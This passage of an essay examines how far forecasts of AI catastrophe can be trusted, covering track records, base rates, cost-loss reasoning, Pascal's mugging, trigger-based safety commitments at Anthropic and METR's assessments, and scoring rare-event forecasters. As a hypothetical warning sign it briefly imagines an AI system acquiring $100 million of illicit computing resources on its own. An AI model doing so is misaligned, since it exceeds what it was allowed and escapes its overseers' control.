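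Using a base rate instead would still require an argument about which comparison is better. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture and none has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by Alexander's rough count, a more intelligent human species has appeared about a dozen times and wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Alexander doesn't endorse either figure.

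Cowen could reply that going ahead does have a record, since fire and printing turned out well on balance. But a good overall record can still be useless for warning of rare events. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Alexander's example of a security guard in a shop that almost nobody wants to rob. The guard assumes every noise is the wind. If one noise in a thousand comes from a robber, the guard is right 99.9% of the time but never warns of a robbery.

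People can make decisions without a forecast. In *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that people who won't put a number on something hard to measure usually end up counting it as zero. A reader responded that we can suspend judgement about the consequences and decide for other reasons, such as moral principles. Without relying on any belief about the next fifteen years, the student might decide based on love of the work, and a government might refuse on principle to restrict people without proof of danger.

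But anyone who defends carrying on because it will probably turn out well is making a forecast, and the strict rule would disqualify many such forecasts along with the engineer's. This objection does little to weaken the proportional rule, because its starting point is explicit. In the earlier example, it was the 2% of similar claims that had come true. Defenders of the rule have to justify that figure, but they never claimed they could do without a starting point.

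### A record needs an argument before it applies

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of an election forecaster who announces an alien landing. We ignore the announcement because we think an alien landing is too unlike an election. Nobody has tested that argument about similarity against outcomes, so the example also creates a difficulty for the strict rule that only a proven track record justifies acting on a forecast.

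A defender of the strict rule might replace the argument with data by measuring how well election forecasters do on other subjects. The results would cover only some subjects. To apply them to alien landings, or to a technology that doesn't exist yet, somebody would again have to argue that the new case resembles the ones measured. Applying the strict rule therefore requires the kind of reasoning that it rules out as a basis for action.

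Defenders of the rule can answer that a short, obvious argument about similarity is much safer than the engineer's long one about the next fifteen years. This is true, and it preserves much of the rule's appeal. But they are then accepting some unproven arguments and rejecting others based on quality, so they have to say what makes an argument good enough.

The proportional rule still holds, but it too requires more than track records, because we have to decide how far to move towards a forecast. In the earlier example, moving a tenth of the way towards a forecast of 60% justified only a small research grant. Moving half the way would take us to 31%, which might justify a large programme. If the forecaster's excellent record is on elections, the right fraction depends on how much of that skill carries over to technology, which we can't learn from the election record.

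### Every method starts without a record

A method has no track record the first time it is right. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, and in 1919 astronomers went to Brazil and the island of Príncipe to check this during an eclipse. People had to organise the expeditions before anyone knew whether the theory would pass. The astronomers also needed an argument to interpret the results. One set of measurements from Brazil appeared to refute Einstein, and they discarded it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Historians and philosophers still disagree about how good that reason was.

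Defenders of the strict rule can reasonably allow people to test a theory before relying on it. Waiting for the result does little harm when the test takes a few months, but the decisive test of a long-range forecast may be the event itself.

Supporters of requiring a track record can also point to all the new methods that were wrong from the start. If one new method in fifty is right, someone who trusts them all will be wrong 49 times and right once. The strict rule is certain to miss the successful one, but knowing this doesn't help anyone recognise it in advance.

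If only a forecaster's own record counts, the proportional rule also misses every first success. Its defenders can avoid this problem by also counting the record of the theory behind the forecast, or of similar past arguments.

### What makes one argument better than another

Finding an argument convincing is only weak evidence that it is right, as supporters of the track-record standard point out, so people who act on arguments need stronger evidence. It helps if the mechanism the argument relies on has already worked elsewhere, as the physics behind estimates of asteroid damage has. If an engineer's forecast relies on an effect that others have measured in similar products, the only doubt is whether that effect extends to the new technology.

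The number of uncertain steps matters too. An argument with five steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones hold, has a

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

chance of holding all the way through. Every step looks solid, which is why long arguments often seem stronger than they are.

This arithmetic can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. If a second, independent route to the same outcome has a 33% chance too, the outcome has a 55% chance overall. Before multiplying, a reader should ask which outcome depends on every step in the chain. If avoiding the upheaval requires five things to go right, each 80% likely, the upheaval has a 67% chance.

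An argument is also better evidence if it implies something that could soon turn out false. If an engineer predicts that prices will halve within three years, people can discover any mistake much earlier than if the engineer says only that change will come eventually.

### Foretelling a fact and explaining it afterwards

Most arguments about the future of a technology begin with well-known facts, such as a long fall in costs. Philosophers call it accommodation when someone builds a theory to fit known facts, and prediction when the theory comes first. Many have thought that prediction supports a theory more strongly. Patrick Maher's 1988 paper *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* lists Leibniz and Karl Popper among those who held this view, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among its opponents.

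The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Maher's main example. One person watches 99 coin tosses, then recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results beforehand, also predicting heads for the hundredth, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both now have the same list and the same evidence for it, but we trust the second person's prediction about the hundredth toss far more.

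The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if only one person in a billion could reliably predict coin tosses, we would be much more likely to have met one of them than to have seen such luck. The first person would have recited a matching list whatever the coin did, so the match is no evidence about their method.

Keynes thought the timing itself was irrelevant, because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason makes the theory more credible. A variation by the philosopher Marc Lange also suggests that timing isn't all that matters. If the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, we trust both people about equally on the next one, because we can see the pattern for ourselves. A successful prediction is therefore most useful to people who can't judge the theory directly,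 including many of the engineer's readers.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that prediction is valuable because of the danger of overfitting. Real data contain random errors, and someone who has all the data can keep adjusting a theory until it fits the errors too. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for this by taking the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model assigns to the data, then subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. Three extra parameters are therefore worth adding only if they raise the logarithm by more than three.

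If we can make that calculation for two models, it doesn't matter when their authors saw the data, but we can't make it for an argument in prose. The engineer may have tried several starting dates and a dozen historical parallels before choosing the ones that fit, and some would have fitted by chance. A prediction that later comes true gives some assurance that the argument's fit wasn't only the result of this kind of selection.

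So the engineer deserves little credit for explaining why costs have fallen, and more for publishing, five years ago, a correct forecast of today's cost, especially if others expected something different. How much credit a correct forecast deserves also depends on how many people were guessing. If a thousand people each predict ten coin tosses, about one will get them all right by luck, and we may hear only about that one.

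If several surprising predictions drawn from an argument have come true, the argument has a track record, even if its author has made no other forecasts. People who demand demonstrated skill and people who trust good arguments can then agree to act on it. They still disagree about arguments whose predictions have not yet been tested.

### When reasonable people start from different places

Some arguments may never face a useful test before the event. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) accepts that we should reason with probabilities, but denies that a figure such as a 15% chance of extinction from AI measures something about the world. In the essay, a probability is canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value from the available evidence. The risk of a large asteroid impact is canonical because new observations of the asteroid's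 orbit bring everyone's estimates closer together.

People disagree about what kind of process AI development is. The essay contrasts Nick Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares it to an approaching asteroid. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. If both views fit the history of AI so far equally well, that history should not change anyone's estimate, whether they began by giving the more pessimistic view a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Evidence twice as likely under that view would raise those estimates only to about 2% and 67%.

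According to the essay, averaging over many theories doesn't necessarily help, because people give more weight to theories that seem simple, and which theories seem simple depends on their framework. New evidence can even push people with different frameworks further apart. If an AI system discovers a large number of security flaws, one side may see evidence that AI abilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while the other sees a warning that will lead to regulation. Also, if "catastrophe" means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can confirm one, since humanity might still recover later.

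The essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't bring the two sides together. That would be true only if the view that AI is dangerous included no prediction about when to expect trouble. Suppose one view implies a 10% chance of catastrophe each year and another implies 0.1%. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is 12% on the first view and 98% on the second. After twenty such years, someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should give the first a probability of only 11%. The essay's claim is much stronger for a view on which the danger begins only once AI passes some threshold, because safe years before that point are little evidence against it.

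The objection also doesn't support assuming that nothing will happen, because a very low probability depends on a framework just as a high one does. It weakens the proportional rule too. That rule pulls an unproven forecast back towards a base rate, and people disagree about the base rate for an unprecedented event. The essay leaves a range of probabilities, whose width depends on how much the frameworks differ, and doesn't conclude that any number is as good as another.

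The essay proposes narrowing that range by having rivals agree beforehand on events that would have to precede the catastrophe, and on how each event should change their estimates. One of its examples is an AI system that acquires $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own. If both sides agree beforehand that this would raise the risk, they can no longer draw opposite conclusions from it. They may still have to act before any such event occurs, and an event that came only a few months before the catastrophe could settle the argument too late.

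## The case for deciding by stakes and choosing measures that need no trusted forecast

People often have to act while a forecast is still disputed. They can weigh their doubts about the engineer alongside the harm the upheaval would cause, what a precaution costs and how much of the harm it would prevent.

### From belief to decision

Two short formulas keep the steps apart. The first is shrinkage, which pulls a forecast back towards the base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened:

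p = w × forecast + (1 − w) × base rate.

Here p is the probability we end up with. The weight w runs from 0, for a source we ignore, to 1, for a source we believe completely. This applies the proportional rule to belief but doesn't specify how to determine a source's weight.

The second formula comes from weather forecasting, where meteorologists call it the cost-loss rule. A fruit grower who hears that frost is possible can pay to heat the orchard overnight. Heating it every night would cost too much, and never heating it would sooner or later ruin a crop. The grower should pay for heating if

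p × harm × share prevented > cost.

Now take a precaution against the engineer's upheaval that costs 1 unit. The upheaval would do 200 units of harm, and the precaution would prevent half of it. It is worth buying if p × 200 × 0.5 is more than 1, which means if p is above 1%. Let the base rate for such upheavals be 0.1% and the engineer's forecast 20%. The first formula then gives a p of 1% when w is about 4.5%, so we need to give the engineer less than a twentieth of the weight we would give a perfectly reliable source. The answer changes a great deal with the size of the harm:

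| Harm | Buy the precaution if p is above | Weight the forecast needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | about 50% |
| 200 | 1% | about 4.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | zero |

In the last row, the base rate alone is enough to break even, so the engineer's forecast hardly matters. In the middle row, someone who gave the engineer a weight of 5% would put the chance of the upheaval at about 1.1% and would still buy the precaution. People can therefore trust forecasters only as far as their demonstrated skill warrants and still take precautions against events they think are very unlikely.

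The same calculation can justify a cheap measure and rule out an expensive one. Suppose a ban on the technology would cost 50 units and prevent all 200 units of harm. Compared with doing nothing, the ban is worthwhile if p is above 25%. But the precaution already prevents half the harm for 1 unit, so the ban would prevent another 100 units of harm for another 49 units of cost. The ban is better than the precaution only if p is above 49%. Even people who accept the engineer's 20% should choose the precaution.

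Few people do this arithmetic in their heads. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called her views techno-optimistic because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would use that word only for estimates about a thousand times lower. In the middle row of the table, a 15% probability would justify spending fifteen times what the precaution costs.

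The cost-loss rule also does not account for who bears the burden, so a government must still justify its restrictions to the people they affect, whatever the result of the calculation.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* raises a different objection. If we adjust a probability for our doubts and then act on the result, we treat a shaky 1% the same as a well-founded 1%, although the shaky one seems to call for more hesitation. The worry is reasonable, but hesitating doesn't have to mean doing nothing. A shaky estimate is more likely to change when somebody investigates it, so it is often a reason to find out more before spending heavily.

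### When the imagined harm has no limit

In the table, making the harm a hundred times larger removed any need for a credible forecaster, so anyone who wants others to act can describe a worse disaster instead of demonstrating skill at forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal happiness or eternal hell outweighs every other consideration. Some people count human extinction as an almost immeasurable loss because it would prevent the lives of everyone who might ever be born. On that view, reducing the risk of extinction should always be everyone's top priority, however small the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor are glad that policymakers give little credence to infinite values, but they think the idea strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

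Enormous stakes don't determine which way we should act. A restriction on AI might have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a two-in-a-million chance of causing it, perhaps by handing the technology to more reckless developers. If we multiply both chances by an immeasurable harm, we get an overwhelming case against the restriction, but swapping the two chances would give an equally overwhelming case for it. Nobody can estimate such small chances well enough to know which is larger.

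Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a remedy in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was criticising donors who multiply rough guesses together and give to whichever charity gets the highest figure. Such a donor would refuse to ruin a $1,000 suit to save a drowning child after guessing wildly that spending $1,000 on medical research might save two lives. The method also rewards charities for secrecy, because publishing details of their work might reveal that they achieve less than the theoretical estimate.

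Karnofsky thinks we should shrink such estimates, as some review sites do. The beer review site BeerAdvocate in effect gave each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three real five-star reviews therefore scored only 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70. This is the shrinkage formula with a weight of 3/13 on the first beer's own average and 200/210 on the second's. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for choosing ten. It had apparently changed the number once before, and its rankings had changed dramatically as a result.

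Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error instead. The mathematics came from Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. If both our prior expectations and the errors in the estimate follow bell curves, the weight on the estimate is

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance),

where variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Karnofsky took a case in which most actions have a value near zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The weight is 1/(1 + X²), and the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²):

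| Claimed value | Weight | Value after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

Karnofsky's formula gives less weight to bolder claims, which deals with the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In this problem, a stranger threatens to harm a vast number of people by magic unless we hand over five dollars. If we allow the threat even a 0.01% chance of being real, the stranger can always name enough victims to make paying seem worthwhile. Under the formula, naming more victims makes the threat weaker.

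The philosophy blog post *error adjusted expected value* (2011) endorsed this analysis because it distinguishes a guess that some frightening future technology will destroy the world from a well-established probability of an asteroid strike. The asteroid estimate keeps nearly all its weight, while the guess gets very little.

But the result assumes that the error grows as fast as the claim. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 3 regardless of the claim, the weight would always be 10%, and a claim of 1,000 would still count for 100. The result also assumes that the value of actions follows a bell curve, under which an action 10 standard deviations above the average would practically never occur. Yet vaccines and a few other inventions have done vastly more good than typical projects, and a prior that allows for such cases would shrink large claims less. Karnofsky had more confidence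 in the intuitions behind the formula than in the formula itself.

People who fear AI can also deny that their case resembles Pascal's mugging. They usually put the risk at 1% or more, not one in a trillion, and they can make their case by counting only the billions of people already alive. That is a good answer to the comparison, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's other complaint, that nobody has a method for telling whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. The cost-loss rule is most useful when the decision stays the same across the whole range of probabilities and harms we can defend, and we should trust the rule much less when the decision depends on the most extreme harm anyone has imagined.

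### Measures that pay off under many forecasts

Policymakers can avoid choosing between 1% and 0.01% by looking for measures that make sense at either figure. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates of AI risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better security for hospital computers, for example, would help against an AI-enabled attack, but it may also pay for itself by stopping ordinary criminals, in which case it is worth buying whatever the value of p.

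In a longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor gave examples of such policies, including requirements to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against known risks. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence.

Their test is stricter than the cost-loss rule. The precaution in the worked example fails it, because someone who buys the precaution loses 1 unit if the danger is negligible. A smoke alarm would fail for the same reason, since the money is lost if the house never catches fire. A strict test makes sense for a government that imposes burdens on people who don't believe in the danger, but a foundation that applied it to its own money would reject every measure that is useful only as insurance.

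Buying information is often better than either acting or waiting. In the middle row, buying the precaution gains nothing on average when p is exactly 1%. A perfect test of whether the upheaval was coming would let us buy the precaution only when we needed it. We would then have a 1% chance of gaining 99 units, so the test would be worth up to 0.99 units, nearly as much as the precaution costs. With p at 0.1%, the test would be worth only about 0.1 units, because we would rarely need the precaution.

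Real tests are imperfect, and they take time. Waiting for the result might mean that the precaution could prevent only a quarter of the harm. In that case, even if the test were free, waiting would be better than acting at once only if p was below about 2%. Above that, the extra harm from the delay would outweigh the money saved on unnecessary precautions. A proposal to wait for more evidence therefore needs its own justification, including an estimate of the harm from the delay.

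AI companies hold much of the relevant information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well people can oversee those systems' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Such figures are useful to people with very different forecasts. Someone who expects slow progress can use them to show that AI still does little of the work, and someone who expects an explosion can use them as an early warning.

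In 2025 researchers disagreed over how much evidence governments should have before regulating AI. Supporters of "evidence-based" AI policy wanted rules based on scientific findings about risks instead of speculation. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks. They added that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used similar demands for evidence to delay regulation. The three wanted the first rules to produce evidence, for example by requiring developers to register their models, report incidents and accept independent assessments.

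The tobacco comparison is only partly fair. By the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which the industry disputed. Such evidence is missing for the most extreme AI risks, and people disagree about what to do in the meantime. The comparison does show that companies with something to lose can exploit a demand for proof, especially if they control the data.

The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who defended evidence-based policy in the journal *Science* that year, also wanted policy to help generate evidence. Both sides could support reporting rules, which cost little and are useful whichever side is right. They would still have reason to disagree if the reports were ambiguous. People who want firm evidence can point out that early rules may target the wrong danger and be hard to repeal. Their critics can reply that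 some harms can't be reversed by the time the evidence is clear.

### Planning for early and late arrival

Keeping options open is useful when people agree that something may happen but disagree about when. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord applies this idea to transformative AI. The term roughly means AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median date is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

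Even people known for expecting AI soon are less certain than they sound. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly all mental tasks. Yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that this will happen by then, and a 10% chance that it will take more than about 25 years. His forecast implies a 28% chance that it happens during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% during all later terms. Ord thinks it would be a mistake to plan only for the next term just because it is the most likely.

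Ord warns officials against two other mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty disappears, when it will probably be too late for anything but a hurried response.

Ord recommends hedging by giving the early arrival of transformative AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. But Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk may be going too far and neglecting projects that may take years to show results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. A book needs about five years to have much influence, and Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner. The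 book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain not to arrive first.

This choice doesn't require much trust in Ord's dates. If a book would do three times as much good as the best quick project, it is still the better choice unless the chance of AI arriving first is above two-thirds. The date matters much more to someone choosing between two projects of nearly equal value. On the other side, Ord argues that fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so direct work may achieve more today.

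Late arrival also affects which plans are sensible. By 2035 the leading companies, technical methods and governments might be different. Ord therefore advises against tailoring everything to the present situation, and against making statements that will discredit the people who made them if nothing dramatic happens for a decade.

A plan that suits many possible arrival dates for a technology can still depend heavily on another forecast. Some campaigners favour an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, and point out that their proposal makes sense whether dangerous systems are two years away or twenty. But if those systems would never have been dangerous, the pause could deprive the world of large benefits. A student who learns skills useful both inside and outside the threatened industry is protected against more kinds of forecasting error.

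### Commitments that wait for a trigger

People who disagree about when something will happen may still agree on what to do if it does. An AI developer can commit to adopting certain safeguards once its models reach a specified level of ability. Someone who thinks the models will never reach that level gives up little by agreeing, while someone who expects them to reach it next year gets a promise of protection. The commitment only works if somebody can measure the ability and there is still time to respond. If the safeguards take six months to build, the specified level has to be one the models reach at least six months before the danger arrives. Choosing that level requires an estimate of how fast the ability is growing.

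Anthropic has had such commitments since September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did at the earlier rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it can "observe or expect" such a doubling.

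On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading.

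Anthropic had good reason to allow for expectations. By the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, researchers have already done the work that produced it. In an earlier amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

A delay could be harmful if AI research is speeding itself up, as Cotra (2026) tries to show in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so for methods alone to double the overall pace, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, the labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts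 the labour speed-up needed today at perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion requires several more assumptions than the measured doubling, and Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. But even a modest chance that it is right makes waiting for settled measurements look risky.

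Relying on observation alone would not have avoided disagreement either. In August, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked this with access to the unredacted report and, according to Zinner, calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

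METR's wider study of the company, published on the same day, estimated that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be well below or above a threshold of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

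Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the redactions covered forecasts for future models, and that Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which models the company means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Without those details, outsiders can't score the forecast behind the decision.

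The trigger has still made the forecasting problem easier. In 2023 nobody had to know when AI would begin to transform its own development, because the policy put off the decision until there was more evidence. A forecast about a company's next few models also resolves much sooner than one about the next fifteen years, so the company could build a track record if it published its predictions.

How confident Anthropic needs to be in the forecast depends on what it does next. At this threshold, it plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from employees and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It also has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Under the cost-loss rule, justifying better monitoring takes much less confidence in the forecast than justifying a long halt to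 development.

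## Whether skill at rare and distant events can be measured

People can meet a demand for a track record only if better forecasters end up with better records. When events are rare, a worse forecaster can have the better record for decades. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, gives an example in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. Suppose the world has a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year, and another always says 0%. In a year without a catastrophe, the first gets a Brier score of 0.02² = 0.0004 and the second gets a perfect 0, so the worse forecaster has the better record until a catastrophe happens.

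If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance that it doesn't happen for ten years in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The chance that it doesn't happen for 34 years is still about 50%, so an official who chose advisers by their scores could easily rely on the wrong one for an entire career.

The order reverses in a year with a catastrophe, when the 0% forecaster scores 1 and the 2% forecaster scores 0.9604. The difference equals the 2% forecaster's total loss over 99 quiet years. Scoring eventually exposes the bad forecaster, but only after the event that people wanted to be warned about.

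### How many forecasts it takes

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the opposite mistake, exaggerating small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of yes-or-no questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The perfect forecaster always reports the true probability. The cautious forecaster does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that we would have to score about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of seeing the perfect forecaster ahead. They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration from a track record.

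These numbers follow from the cautious forecaster's minimum probability, ε (epsilon), which here is 0.01. The two forecasters give different forecasts only when the true probability is below ε, which happens on a fraction ε of the questions. On those questions, the cautious forecaster's Brier score is worse by roughly ε² on average, so the disadvantage over all questions is roughly ε × ε² = ε³, or one part in a million. With the logarithmic score, the disadvantage is roughly ε on the affected questions and ε² overall.

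Luck has a much larger effect on scores than this disadvantage does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so luck typically moves the average of N scores by √(0.1/N). We can detect the disadvantage only if that movement is well below it, so N must be on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score and 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score.

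Nearly all of this luck comes from questions that aren't about rare events. If the perfect forecaster gives an election result a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, their score gets worse, while the cautious forecaster was answering a different question. If both had answered the election question, both would have said 60% and received the same score, so the luck would have cancelled out.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider this design, so the figures for it are a new calculation from their assumptions. When both forecasters answer the same questions, we can look at the difference between their scores on each one. To be 95% sure of the right ranking, we need about

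N ≈ 2.7 × variance of the difference / (average difference)².

For the Brier score, the average difference is ε³/3 and its variance is only about ε⁴/3, which gives N ≈ 8/ε², or about 80,000 questions. The logarithmic score needs about 110,000. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, we also avoid wasting 99% of the questions, and the number falls to roughly a thousand:

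| Design | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same questions, all probabilities | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Same questions, only events below 1% | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

A thousand rare events are about enough to tell the perfect forecaster from the cautious one, who says 1% every time. The events' true probabilities average 0.5%, so the perfect forecaster expects five of them to happen, while the cautious one expects ten. Counting how many happen usually shows which forecaster was closer.

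Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% had been right, the chance of none happening would have been only about 5%. The smaller the risk, the more questions we need. Catching a forecaster who never goes below one in 10,000 would take about 100,000 questions, even if every event were rarer than that.

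Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that ordinary track records provide almost no evidence of skill at forecasting tail risks, but they are wrong that no record could provide it. The calculation assumes that the events are independent. Asking whether a nuclear war will start on each of the next thousand days would be much closer to one test than to a thousand.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring encourages forecasters to exaggerate. They think an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of their range because the logarithmic score penalizes a missed catastrophe so severely. But the best answer under either score is the average of the range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 2% should say about 1%. They acknowledge this in a footnote, but suggest that the middle of someone's range may be closer to what we mean by their true belief.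 The average is still the right number to use when deciding whether to take a precaution.

### Tests made of rare events

Forecasting tournaments have mostly avoided rare events. In the US intelligence-sponsored contests that produced the first superforecasters, the organisers chose events that question writers thought were between 10% and 90% likely, because they wanted questions on which people could show skill. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain this choice in *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had called superforecasting a masquerade that pretends to measure tail risks. Tetlock and colleagues say that measuring tail risks was never the aim. They concede that nobody has tested whether their way of choosing and training forecasters works for such risks, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events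 get rarer. Neither side knows how rare an event has to be before the benefit disappears.

Their own rough figures suggest how hard this is. Superforecasters who raise the alarm for half of the events that happen also raise it for 16% of those that don't, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. That improvement is valuable when events are common. But if only one of a thousand possible threats is real, superforecasters with the same skill would raise about 160 false alarms and have a 50% chance of catching the real threat.

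Tetlock and colleagues still think Taleb's side needs probabilities. Taleb wants society to take precautions against disasters that could spread through a whole system, but accepts that some warnings are frivolous. Picking out the serious ones requires at least a rough judgement of how likely each disaster is. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefers had raised their estimate of the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a good track record.

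This kind of skill can, in principle, be tested. Asking whether each of the world's roughly 195 countries will have a coup in each month of a year would produce more than 2,300 questions, nearly all about unlikely events. Coups in neighbouring countries may be related, so the questions would amount to fewer than 2,300 independent tests, but they would still measure this skill much better than a thousand questions about close elections.

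There is some evidence that people can usefully distinguish between small probabilities. A study of numerical forecasts found that forecasts become less accurate when people must use words or a few broad categories instead of exact numbers. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tries to give early warning of mass atrocities, asked the researchers about the study, and one of them, Jeffrey Friedman, said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

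Someone who passed such a test would have shown skill at forecasting coups, but that skill might not carry over to a new technology, just as the election forecaster's skill might not have carried over to alien landings. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* asks what outcome could show that a 30% chance of AI catastrophe was wrong, since the estimate allows for both outcomes. A 30% chance of rain tomorrow also allows for both, but we can check the weather forecaster's other 30% forecasts, and we have no similar set of cases for AI catastrophe.

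### Scoring forecasters against one another

Asking more questions isn't enough when events are distant as well as rare, because nobody can wait for the answers. Extinction also removes the incentive to be accurate. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* (Dickens, 2025) relays a report that some Metaculus users have joked about giving low estimates of extinction because nobody will score them if everyone is dead.

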